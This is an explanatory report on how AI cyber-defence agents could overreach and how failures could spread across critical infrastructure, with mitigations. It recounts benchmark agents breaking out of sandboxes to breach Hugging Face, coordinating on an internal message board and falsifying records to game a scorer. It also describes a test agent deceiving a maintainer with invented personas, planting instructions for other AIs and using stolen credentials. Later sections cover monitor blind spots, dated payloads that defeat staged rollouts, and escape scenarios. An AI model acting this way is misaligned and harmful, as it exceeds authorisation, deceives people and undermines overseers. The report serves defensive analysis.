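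The summary also says that "no adversarial prompting was involved", which is true of the document agents but not quite of the others. A simulated attacker who had got into the company's chat system asked for the malware, and the person who wanted the password published was also malicious. Neither told the agents to defeat a security control, so the agents decided to do that themselves. But these two cases are borderline between misalignment and hijacking, and an operator who wants to prevent them should also consider who can send the agent requests.

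MegaCorp had an administrator's password in a script and a secret key in its wiki's source code, so Irregular is generous in saying that the company did everything right by conventional standards. Irregular's own report calls the exposed password a common bad practice. Real networks are full of such mistakes, though, and companies buy defensive agents partly to find them.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

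Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must write a working exploit for a program with a known vulnerability. To prove success, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data hidden on the target system. To measure everything the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could all fetch software from the same internal package store, called Artifactory.

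About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards included in the public version.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July one of them found that it could leave messages for other agents in Artifactory, and within hours more than 50 agents were using it as a message board.

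OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study what the agents did next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose files when they processed it, and by that afternoon another agent could run its own commands there. According to OpenAI, the agents then ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster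 of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online, and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold some. METR instead thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. The agents on the board had worked out within hours how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had little need to look for solutions. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they wanted to trick it.

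METR had AI tools classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully, and an agent might want another agent's records either to learn about the scorer or to find solutions, so the two accounts differ less than they first appear to. In both, the agents overreached to game the evaluation.

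The scorer, as it turned out, made no such check. The agents could have passed by handing in the flags they had already calculated.

The agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one noted in its reasoning. Another reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. But one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to a dataset because it counted as social engineering. Across about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

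Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their actions, in small tests meant to fool the scorer. METR found only rare, weak signs of agents reasoning about how to hide from people, so the breach is much better evidence of gaming the scorer than of scheming. METR says it can't rule out stronger cases.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That may well be true, but Hugging Face still lost control of production servers. The absence of malice would matter little to a hospital whose defensive agent took down its network while pursuing a better score.

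METR acknowledges several limits to its account. Three people had six days at OpenAI's offices, and the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. That model was one of the two in the attack, and it made mistakes that they took some time to catch. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report marks every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of the model.

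### Why OpenAI thinks it happened

OpenAI's technical report describes a problem that had been developing for months, although the company calls the breach an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents to coincide.

During training, a model tries many tasks and receives a reward when it passes an automatic check for success. The reward makes whatever the model did more likely next time. In one training task, an agent had to change the time shown on a social media post through an interface that offered no way to do so. It discovered that its browser ran with full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and earned the reward. In another, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more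 common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

The longer OpenAI let an agent work on an ExploitGym task, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. Tasks that had never been solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed there.

The agents had also been improvising message boards during training since May, and in late June they gained administrator rights over Artifactory. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them. This combination of events may have been rare, but the agents had repeatedly shown the behaviour behind it.

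### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own incident in the same month. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system and stopped the evaluation within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been testing seven models on simulated networks, where the agent has to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

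In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The 21% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's natural rate of misconduct.

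That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had hijacked the agent, but it tried to hijack other AI systems by planting instructions where it expected those systems to read and follow them. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

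Like OpenAI, AISI explains the behaviour as the agent trying to finish a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so bad task design can't be the whole cause. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told.

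This deception was more elaborate than any METR reported, and it targeted people. As far as AISI can tell, the agent still lied to complete its task, which makes this a case of overreach. AISI doesn't yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real, and says its findings so far are mixed. An agent that thought it was deceiving characters in an exercise is less alarming than one that knew it was deceiving real people, but a defender that can't tell a drill from live service still has a serious fault.

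AISI discusses its incident alongside others that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported. It concludes that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority in internal research or with privileged access, as well as from people who deliberately misuse public models. Defensive agents with administrator rights have this kind of access.

### Would a defender at work do the same?

These agents were taking hacking tests or doing office work in the MegaCorp simulation, and none was doing cyber-defence. Whether the results apply to a deployed defensive agent depends on which of the experimental conditions it shares.

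| Condition | In the tests | In a deployed defensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber skill | Very high in the OpenAI and AISI tests | Often as high, since vendors build on the same models |
| Tools | Free use of commands, and sometimes the internet | Free use of commands, and in some products administrator rights |
| Pressure to persist | Long running times, urgent wording, a model trained not to give up | Urgent alerts and instructions to resolve them |
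| Blocked tasks | Impossible challenges, missing files, denied access | Flaws with no patch, machines the agent can't reach |
| Cyber classifiers | Off at OpenAI and AISI | On by default, but relaxed for some vetted users |
| Goal | A flag, a score or a finished errand | A safer network, usually judged by some count |
| Network boundary | Leaky, misconfigured or deliberately open | Varies, and the agent often has authority to cross it |

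A defensive goal is less reassuring than it looks, because the trouble began with tasks that did not involve hacking. An agent told to protect a company does start from a better place than one on a hacking benchmark, which is rewarded for breaking into things and can misjudge where to stop. But on 8 May OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete, with links to Google Drive files that it couldn't fetch because it had no internet access. The agent tried to compromise Artifactory to get them. Four days later another agent couldn't reach a file of protein data it needed and wrote the first note asking other agents for help. Irregular's agents were also doing ordinary work, fetching documents and storing backups. In each case an obstacle stood between a capable agent and the end of its task, and a defence agent would meet such obstacles through much of its incident response work.

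OpenAI argues that its products have protections that the tests lacked. In preliminary experiments, it found that models in ExploitGym compromised out-of-scope infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its Codex product. It also found that Codex's auto-review mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined. OpenAI produced these findings itself and had an interest in favourable results, but the reduction is so large that the true effect is probably substantial even if the measurement is off.

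OpenAI gives only the relative figure, but a buyer would also need the rate that remains, because an agent that handles thousands of alerts a year has many chances to run into a blocked task. In the Friendly Fire experiment, auto-review approved a disguised hostile program, though in that case an attacker was trying to deceive it.

The classifiers are of limited use here because they block cyber tasks that could do harm, and a defensive agent needs to do many of those tasks, such as proving that a flaw is real. AI companies therefore relax the blocks for vetted security staff. OpenAI says its standard safeguards would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, but a classifier that strict would probably also block much legitimate penetration testing. Instructions that define the agent's scope, and a second model that checks each risky step, are easier to use in defensive products.

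None of these accounts describes a deployed defensive agent doing anything like this. AISI says there is "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios", which is weaker than evidence that it hasn't happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI, which monitors its agents more closely than most customers could, yet it still took a week after the intrusion ended to recognise them. A manufacturer whose agent used a password without permission to close a ticket might never find out, and would have no obvious reason to publish the fact if it did.

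The closest examples from ordinary use involve coding agents, and Irregular cites two that acted roughly as the MegaCorp backup agent did. In February 2026, one met a password prompt while trying to stop a web server, found another route to full control of the machine, and took it without asking. The other picked up login tokens from its environment, including one it knew belonged to another user. The first case comes from a user's Reddit post and the second from an Anthropic document, so the second deserves more weight.

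Developers have published few ratings of this risk, and those measure something different from what a network's owner would want to know. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic rated the risk that sabotage by its deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low but not negligible. The report covered models from that summer, well before Mythos 5. It also rated only catastrophic risk, so an agent deleting one factory's firewall rule would not change the rating.

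The evidence suggests that deployed defensive agents are likely to overreach sooner or later, and some may already have. Several models from at least two companies have overreached in different settings, and the conditions that trigger it are common in defensive work. Gaming is nearly as well supported, but it is less clear how much of it would persist outside training and tests, because a deployed agent usually has no score to earn. The agent might still act on habits that earlier rewards produced. A case for scheming by a defensive agent would have to rest mostly on staged laboratory scenarios and on the argument that scheming would be hard to detect.

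### Telling defence from attack

Almost any security team will notice if an office assistant turns off the antivirus program, changes an administrator's password and scans the network. A defensive agent may do all of that as part of its routine work. It stops services that an intruder is using, resets credentials that may have leaked, and probes machines for open ports. Security software detects intruders mostly by looking for these actions, so an operator has to exempt the agent from some alarms or receive more than it can handle.

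When misconduct is rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent makes 5,000 privileged changes a month and one of them is misconduct. A monitor that catches 95% of misconduct and wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate changes would still raise about 50 false alarms a month, and a flagged change would have about a 2% chance of being misconduct. The staff who check those alarms will reasonably learn to expect an innocent explanation.

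On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected something scanning the research network for open ports. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop. They had identified the source correctly but wrongly dismissed the activity, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe systems. Staff could dismiss suspicious scanning by a defence agent for the same reason if its job is to scan the company's network.

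Irregular's experiments offer a similar lesson on a smaller scale. The agents used tools they had permission to use, and their traffic looked legitimate. The analyst had created an administrator's session with the wiki's real key, so the web firewall accepted it as valid. Each request was normal in itself, but the agent was not authorised to make it.

In such cases, defence differs from attack in the reason for an action and whether anybody authorised it. The same command to turn off an antivirus program is sensible if the program has begun deleting a hospital's own records by mistake, but misconduct if the agent issues it only so that a download can finish. Logs that the agent can't alter would record that the protection went off at 14:05, but not the reason for it.

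An operator can look for the reason for an agent's action in the text the model produces as it works through a problem. This helped a great deal in the Hugging Face case, where the agents wrote openly about cheating. Before using the stolen password, the backup agent at MegaCorp also explained that the server was critical and the download urgent. Overreach may be easy to recognise in such text because the agent treats its excuse as a good one. But somebody has to read it, and METR's three investigators could not get through 1,300 transcripts without AI help.

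METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it used to help review transcripts, often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change sound routine. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second one, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. A company that uses one AI system to supervise another could get similar reports, which justify its defensive agent's actions by citing an urgent ticket and the approval of other agents.

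## How one failure could spread across critical infrastructure

If supervisors mistake a defensive agent's harmful action for routine work, nobody will stop the next one either. The damage then depends on how many machines the agent can change and how quickly its commands reach them. It could be worst in critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water, hospitals and transport, because a failure there hurts people with no connection to the agent's buyer.

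### From one command to many organisations

Suppose an agent that installs patches for a group of twelve hospitals sends out a faulty one that stops computers from starting. A technician installing it ward by ward would notice the fault after two or three machines. But the agent works through the management plane, so one command makes machines at all twelve hospitals install the patch within minutes of each other, before a failure at one hospital can warn the rest.

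If the agent's vendor sends all its customers a patch that stops machines from starting, a water company and a bank may lose the use of their computers on the same night. Each organisation sees only its own problem at first, so the night staff at a hospital, for example, will probably suspect a local fault. It may take an hour of phone calls before anyone suspects the patch. By then the tools for undoing it may have failed too, because they run on the same kind of machine or can't contact a computer that won't start.

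Security engineers call widespread reliance on one product a software monoculture, by analogy with farmland where every field grows the same crop and one disease can destroy the whole harvest. AI models could create a monoculture that buyers don't notice. A hospital, its bank and its electricity supplier might buy security products from three vendors that all use the same model. If a sentence planted by an attacker manipulates one of their agents, it might well manipulate the other two.

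A faulty update file can crash every compatible machine that loads it, but agents that share a model are less likely to all fail at once. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes that engineers usually build randomness into LLMs, so the same input doesn't always produce the same response. If three agents run on one model but read different logs, they probably won't make the same mistake in the same minute.

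### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's endpoint protection product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on customers' machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company tested new versions of the sensor on its own staff first, then on early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company also sent out small configuration files listing new kinds of suspicious behaviour to look for. These files skipped this staged testing because the company had to keep up with attackers.

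At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files containing faulty data. The program that should have rejected the file had a bug and approved it. The sensor then tried to read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had trusted the file partly because four earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the world's total. Microsoft says the disruption was disproportionately large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

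The damage could have been worse. Macs and Linux machines did not crash, and neither did Windows machines that were off or offline during those 78 minutes. The crashes were obvious and left the data on the disks intact.

After CrowdStrike withdrew the file, many computers that had already crashed kept crashing at each restart before they could download the correction. Someone often had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and on encrypted machines they might need a recovery key first. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so the recovery rate among crashed machines was lower.

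No attacker or AI agent was involved. But CrowdStrike let its configuration files skip the stages because attackers move quickly, and companies want agents to act without approval for the same reason.

### NotPetya

In June 2017, hackers believed to work for Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. The Columbia University case study *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) traces it to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used for paying taxes. The hackers broke into the company that made M.E.Doc and put a backdoor in the program's updates, much as attackers later did with SolarWinds.

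The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odesa. The day before the NotPetya attack, an administrator with rights over the company's whole network had logged on to that computer to list what was on it. NotPetya stole the administrator's credential from the computer and used it to spread. Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, says in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that 55,000 personal computers and 7,000 servers were infected within seven minutes. Maersk's staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network.

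According to Banks, a Maersk executive, the company had patched its machines against one of the methods NotPetya used to spread, but the malware had others and used an administrator's stolen credential to reach the rest of the network. He guesses that the attack would have reached only 400 to 500 machines if nobody had held permanent administrator rights. A defensive agent that logs in to every machine with one powerful credential could leave it where malware can find it, as the administrator did.

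Maersk had also planned and budgeted for a redesign of its network's security, but never carried it out. Steinberg and colleagues report that the redesign did not count towards the bonuses of the executives responsible. Without barriers between offices, an infection in Ukraine spread around the world and paralysed 17 of the company's 76 ports.

Maersk's recovery nearly failed. The company had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that map the network and control who can use what. Any one of them could be restored from the others, but nobody had planned for losing them all at once. Staff eventually found a surviving copy in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline during the attack. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so one employee carried it to Nigeria and another flew it to Britain.

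Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but full recovery took nearly two months. Meanwhile, employees took orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts. Port authorities let the company move goods without customs clearance for four weeks, and Banks says 95% of its containers arrived on time. The White House put the worldwide damage at $10 billion, including $870 million at the drug company Merck.

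### Welchia, the worm that installed patches

The closest precedent for a misguided defensive agent is Welchia, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). In August 2003, another worm, Blaster, was spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in July. About a week later, somebody released Welchia, which entered through the same flaw. According to Smarter MSP, a vendor's blog, Welchia removed Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, and was set to delete itself on 1 January 2004.

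Each copy of Welchia looked for machines to repair by sending test messages to large numbers of network addresses. Thousands of copies doing this at once produced more traffic than some networks could carry. The staff director of the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, a network for US naval forces, called the result "an unintentional denial-of-service attack" in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003). The Department of Veterans Affairs had coped well with Blaster, but Welchia overloaded its network.

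Accounts differ on how badly Welchia disrupted the Navy's network. Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, cites a press report that three quarters of the network was unusable, and thinks the episode should end any enthusiasm for defensive worms. IT World Canada cites a Navy statement that Welchia affected only the unclassified part of the network and that the network had not gone offline.

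According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), the Marine Corps escaped because it had not finished moving to the shared intranet. Agencies that had installed the July patch everywhere were also better protected, since Welchia couldn't enter patched machines, but many had patched only some of their machines.

Nobody had authorised Welchia to touch any of these computers, so it had no operator who could stop it. An authorised agent could still cause the same problem. If a company runs an agent on each of 20,000 machines, and they all respond to an alert by scanning the network for the intruder, the scans could overload the network even if every agent is working correctly. Agents in different organisations could also trigger each other. One company's agent might scan a supplier's connection for signs of an attack, and the supplier's agent might treat the scan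 as an attack and cut the connection.

A manager at the US tax service drew a sensible lesson from Welchia, telling Nextgov that agencies needed tools that could "touch the entire enterprise at once", because any machine they missed was vulnerable. Such tools speed up patching, but they can also spread a fault faster.

### The arithmetic of a staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the vendor sends a change to a small group of machines first and to the rest only after a waiting period. Suppose a vendor doesn't use stages and updates 10,000 of its 1,000,000 machines a minute, and the update crashes each machine on arrival. If the vendor notices and stops the update after 78 minutes, as CrowdStrike did, 78 × 10,000 = 780,000 machines will have crashed. All the numbers except the 78 minutes are invented for illustration.

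Now suppose the vendor sends the update to 1% of the machines, which takes one minute, and then waits 24 hours. It still notices the fault after 78 minutes, but only 10,000 machines have crashed.

The wait between stages has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a fault. If the vendor waits only 60 minutes, delivery resumes in minute 61 and runs for another 17 minutes, raising the total to 180,000. If the vendor updates a first group of F machines, waits w minutes, then updates r machines a minute until it stops after T minutes in all, the number affected is the larger of F and r(T − w), up to the size of the fleet. The first group must also resemble the rest. If it consists of the vendor's own laptops, the vendor will miss a fault that appears only on hospital equipment.

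An attacker can defeat the waiting period by setting the payload, the part of the update that does the damage, to run on a date a week away. The first 10,000 machines work normally for 24 hours, so the vendor releases the update to the other 990,000, which takes 99 minutes. On that date, the payload runs on all 1,000,000 machines at once.

| Rollout | When the payload acts | Machines affected |
|---|---|---|
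| No stages | On arrival | 780,000 |
| 1% first, then a 60-minute wait | On arrival | 180,000 |
| 1% first, then a 24-hour wait | On arrival | 10,000 |
| 1% first, then a 24-hour wait | On a fixed date a week later | 1,000,000 |

Even when the update is released in stages, the dormant payload reaches more machines than the immediate crash did without stages, because no early crash warns the vendor to stop. An attacker would set the payload to trigger on a fixed date rather than after a countdown from installation, since a countdown would end a day sooner on the first group and warn the vendor. The vendor could wait longer between stages, but an attacker who knows the schedule can choose a later date. The SolarWinds backdoor also had a built-in delay.

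Somebody might still find the payload by examining the update during the wait. Staging also still protects very well against a defensive agent's honest mistakes, because most faulty patches that crash machines do so soon after installation. It protects less well against a hijacker or a misaligned agent that knows about the waiting period, or against a patch that leaves a security hole open without any obvious sign.

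### Where switching off can do damage

Office computers usually survive a bad update, and staff can reinstall their software. A failure in operational technology (OT) can injure people, because OT systems run things such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic signals. CISA's guidance therefore distinguishes security from safety, by which it means physical safety.

Isolating a laptop that might be infected disrupts its owner's work for a morning, but isolating the controller of a running process may leave engineers unable to monitor or adjust that process, which could do more harm than the intruder. Some equipment also can't simply be restarted after an unexpected stop. The rotor of a large steam turbine has to keep turning slowly as it cools or it may bend, and metal can solidify inside a blast furnace that stops unexpectedly. Many plants therefore install updates only during planned shutdowns,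 which may be months apart.

Plants have separate safety systems that shut a process down when, for example, its pressure or temperature leaves a permitted range. These can turn a computer error into a harmless but expensive shutdown. In March 2008 an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in the US state of Georgia updated a computer on the business network that exchanged data with the plant's control system. When the computer restarted, it reset some of that data. The safety systems treated the missing readings as a loss of cooling water and shut down a reactor for 48 hours. This was the right response to those readings, but it shows that an update on the business network can stop a reactor.

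Many operators also keep OT apart from office networks. They often describe the separation with the Purdue model, which numbers the layers from level 0 (sensors and motors) to levels 4 and 5 (business systems). CISA's guidance places LLMs mostly at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data copied out of the plant. It also lists autonomous defence of both OT and office systems as a function at those levels. A defensive agent there might only read exported data and advise the engineers. But if it manages the firewall between the layers, as in the earlier manufacturer example, the separation depends on the agent.

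CISA warns that prompt injection against AI used in a plant could lead to a compromise that cascades through the network. It also warns that false alarms from the AI could distract operators or cause needless downtime, and that engineers who can't tell why a model acted may take longer to recover. Operators could also lose the skill of running equipment by hand, according to CISA.

Attackers have damaged physical equipment through computers, but rarely. By most estimates, the Stuxnet worm destroyed roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010. It changed their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. In 2014 the German government reported that intruders had reached a steel mill's controls from its office network and left a blast furnace unable to shut down properly, which caused massive damage. In both cases the attackers knew the industrial process in detail. The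 need for such knowledge is less reassuring than it used to be, because a defensive agent can read a plant's manuals and network diagrams and so may have some of it.

### The attacks on Polish energy in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during severe winter weather, attackers tried to destroy computers at more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, says the plant heats the homes of almost half a million customers. At the renewable sites, the attackers damaged firmware, the built-in software a device needs to start. Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure* adds that they disabled protection relays, which disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous.

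*Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that the wind and solar sites kept generating electricity, although the grid operator could no longer monitor or control them as intended. The attackers had been stealing data from the large plant since March, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that their attempts to set off the destructive program there failed.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) disclosed that the attackers had also reached a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The operators responded quickly and nobody lost heating. The attackers had come in through a private section of a mobile phone network, where a faulty setting allowed any connected device to contact any other. CERT Polska found that the same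 setting was common among Polish organisations, so a similar attack might have worked at many other sites.

These attackers intended to cause destruction in midwinter and had months of access to one of the plants. The heat stayed on, which is good evidence that damage to computers, even in OT, often stops well short of disaster. It is weaker evidence about an attack on many more plants at once, when experienced staff and spare parts would be harder to find.

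### What a catastrophe would also require

To cause a catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or a country without basic services for weeks, a fault that spreads widely would probably also have to destroy the means of recovery, affect several essential sectors at once, and cause physical harm. None of the incidents above did all of this.

| Incident | Several sectors at once | Recovery | Physical effects |
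|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes, in many countries | Slow, but data and backups survived | Disrupted health care |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes, including shipping, medicine and banking | Nearly impossible at Maersk | Stopped ports and vaccine production |
| Welchia, 2003 | Mainly government networks | Fairly quick once the traffic stopped | None of note |
| Poland, 2025 | Mainly energy | Some devices lost their firmware | Stopped a turbine, but heat continued |

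Damaged firmware can make recovery much slower, because technicians may have to visit each device or replace it. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, attackers got into the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite service and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The attack also cut remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, though they kept running. A defensive agent with rights to update firmware or manage backups could do similar damage to the devices it maintains.

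If several sectors fail together, each failure makes the other sectors harder to restore. Engineers restarting a power grid need working communications, but phone masts have batteries that may last only a few hours. Hospital generators need fuel deliveries. The danger grows the longer the fault lasts.

Several barriers can limit how far a failure spreads. Infrastructure companies use equipment of many makes and ages, and a command that ruins one controller may have no effect on another. Separating networks can also contain a fault, and even accidental separation helped the Marine Corps and Maersk's office in Ghana. People can often run equipment by hand, too. When attackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, crews restored it within hours, largely by going to substations and closing the switches themselves.

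All of these barriers could weaken. Companies save money by standardising equipment and managing it centrally. CISA has warned about the loss of manual skills, and manual operation was the barrier that mattered most in Ukraine and Poland. An estimate that treats the conditions for catastrophe as independent would be too low, because an attacker who wants to destroy a network will usually target its backups too.

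On this evidence, an accidental error by a single defensive agent is much more likely to cause an expensive outage lasting days than a national catastrophe. A catastrophe is more plausible if an attacker has prepared the attack and controls an agent with access rights in many organisations, or if an agent keeps causing damage while people try to recover.

### If nobody could switch the agent off

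Some researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for AI systems that could run a hacking campaign for weeks or months without human help. To qualify, a system must be able to do at least roughly what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million. The researchers focus mainly on offensive systems and say an operator could lose control if the system is misaligned, an adversary takes it over, or many agents interact in ways nobody foresaw.

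An escaped system would still have to buy or steal computing power, hide, and resist attempts to shut it down. The researchers expect that early systems might fail at this and stop running before they did much damage. One that succeeded could be as hard to remove as botnets, networks of hijacked computers that have sometimes survived for years despite police action. Even then, they think authorities might limit it to a persistent nuisance, unless it learned to improve itself quickly or found a government willing to shelter it. They describe the most extreme scenarios as highly speculative.

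They estimate that such systems could become feasible between late 2028 and mid-2030, based on what they call a naive extension of past trends. The earlier date starts from a model with about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person around six and a half hours. METR has since estimated that a newer model can handle tasks of 16 hours or more, the most its tests can reliably measure, so such systems may become feasible before late 2028. But success at long software tasks doesn't show that a model could pay for its own computers or hide for months.

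The agents that attacked Hugging Face had some of the necessary abilities. They coordinated in large numbers, found credentials and kept going for days. But they depended on OpenAI to run the models that made their decisions, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the run.

A defensive agent that escaped its operator's control would start with advantages that an outside attacker has to gain, such as administrator rights, a map of the network and exemptions from some alarms. The same researchers warn that these make a compromised defensive agent exceptionally dangerous. In most commercial products, however, the AI company runs the model on its own computers and could cut the agent off. To keep running, the agent would need to access another suitable model or copy its own, and the largest models' files can run to terabytes, which are hard to move unnoticed. An organisation that runs a downloaded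 model on its own machines can't rely on the vendor to cut the agent off. Its administrators would have to shut the agent down themselves, and the agent might have permission to lock their accounts.

The researchers also worry about nuclear escalation. Conventional and nuclear forces increasingly share satellites and communication networks, so during a crisis a government might mistake a cyber intrusion for preparation for a first strike. Senior US commanders have judged the cyber threat to their current nuclear command systems fairly minimal, partly because old equipment has few connections. A defensive agent could contribute to such a crisis only if a military gave it control over the shared satellites or networks, for instance by letting it disconnect a communications network that it had flagged as compromised.

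An agent could do great damage quickly. The NotPetya malware spread through the shipping company Maersk's network in seven minutes, and cutting off an agent's model after an hour would be too late to stop a failure that fast. Losing control of the agent would matter more during the recovery. Maersk's staff could rebuild the network in ten days partly because the malware did not adapt to what they were doing. An agent that was still running could read the recovery plan, delete the backups listed in it and attack each server again as it came back online.

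## Limiting what a defensive agent can do, and what the limits cost

An operator has to set limits on a defensive agent before it acts, because a failure can spread faster than people can respond. Most limits also take away something the agent could have used against an intruder.

Suppose a hospital's defensive agent detects at three in the morning that a pharmacist's account has logged in to the medication server from a foreign address. Its planned response is to take the server off the network. If an intruder has the pharmacist's password, isolating the server may keep them from reaching other machines. But if the pharmacist is on holiday and checking something for a colleague, the wards lose access to their medication records unnecessarily.

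### Narrow credentials that expire

For this job, the agent has to read sign-in records and disconnect one server. It doesn't need the right to wipe the server, delete accounts or disconnect other machines, but a permanent administrator credential would give it all of those rights.

The hospital can apply least privilege with just-in-time credentials. To isolate the medication server, the agent requests permission from a separate service. The service checks that the request comes from the agent and that the server has an open alert. It then issues a token that allows only this action and expires after perhaps ten minutes, so anyone who finds it an hour later can't use it.

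The token should also stay out of any text the model reads. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the company's red team, staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses. They found credentials in configuration files and command histories, and could often get an agent to print them in its chat window even when they had no other way to get data out. To avoid this, a separate program can fetch the credential and attach it once the model has written the request. The most common fault was that some agents held one employee's credentials but took orders from anyone on the internal network.

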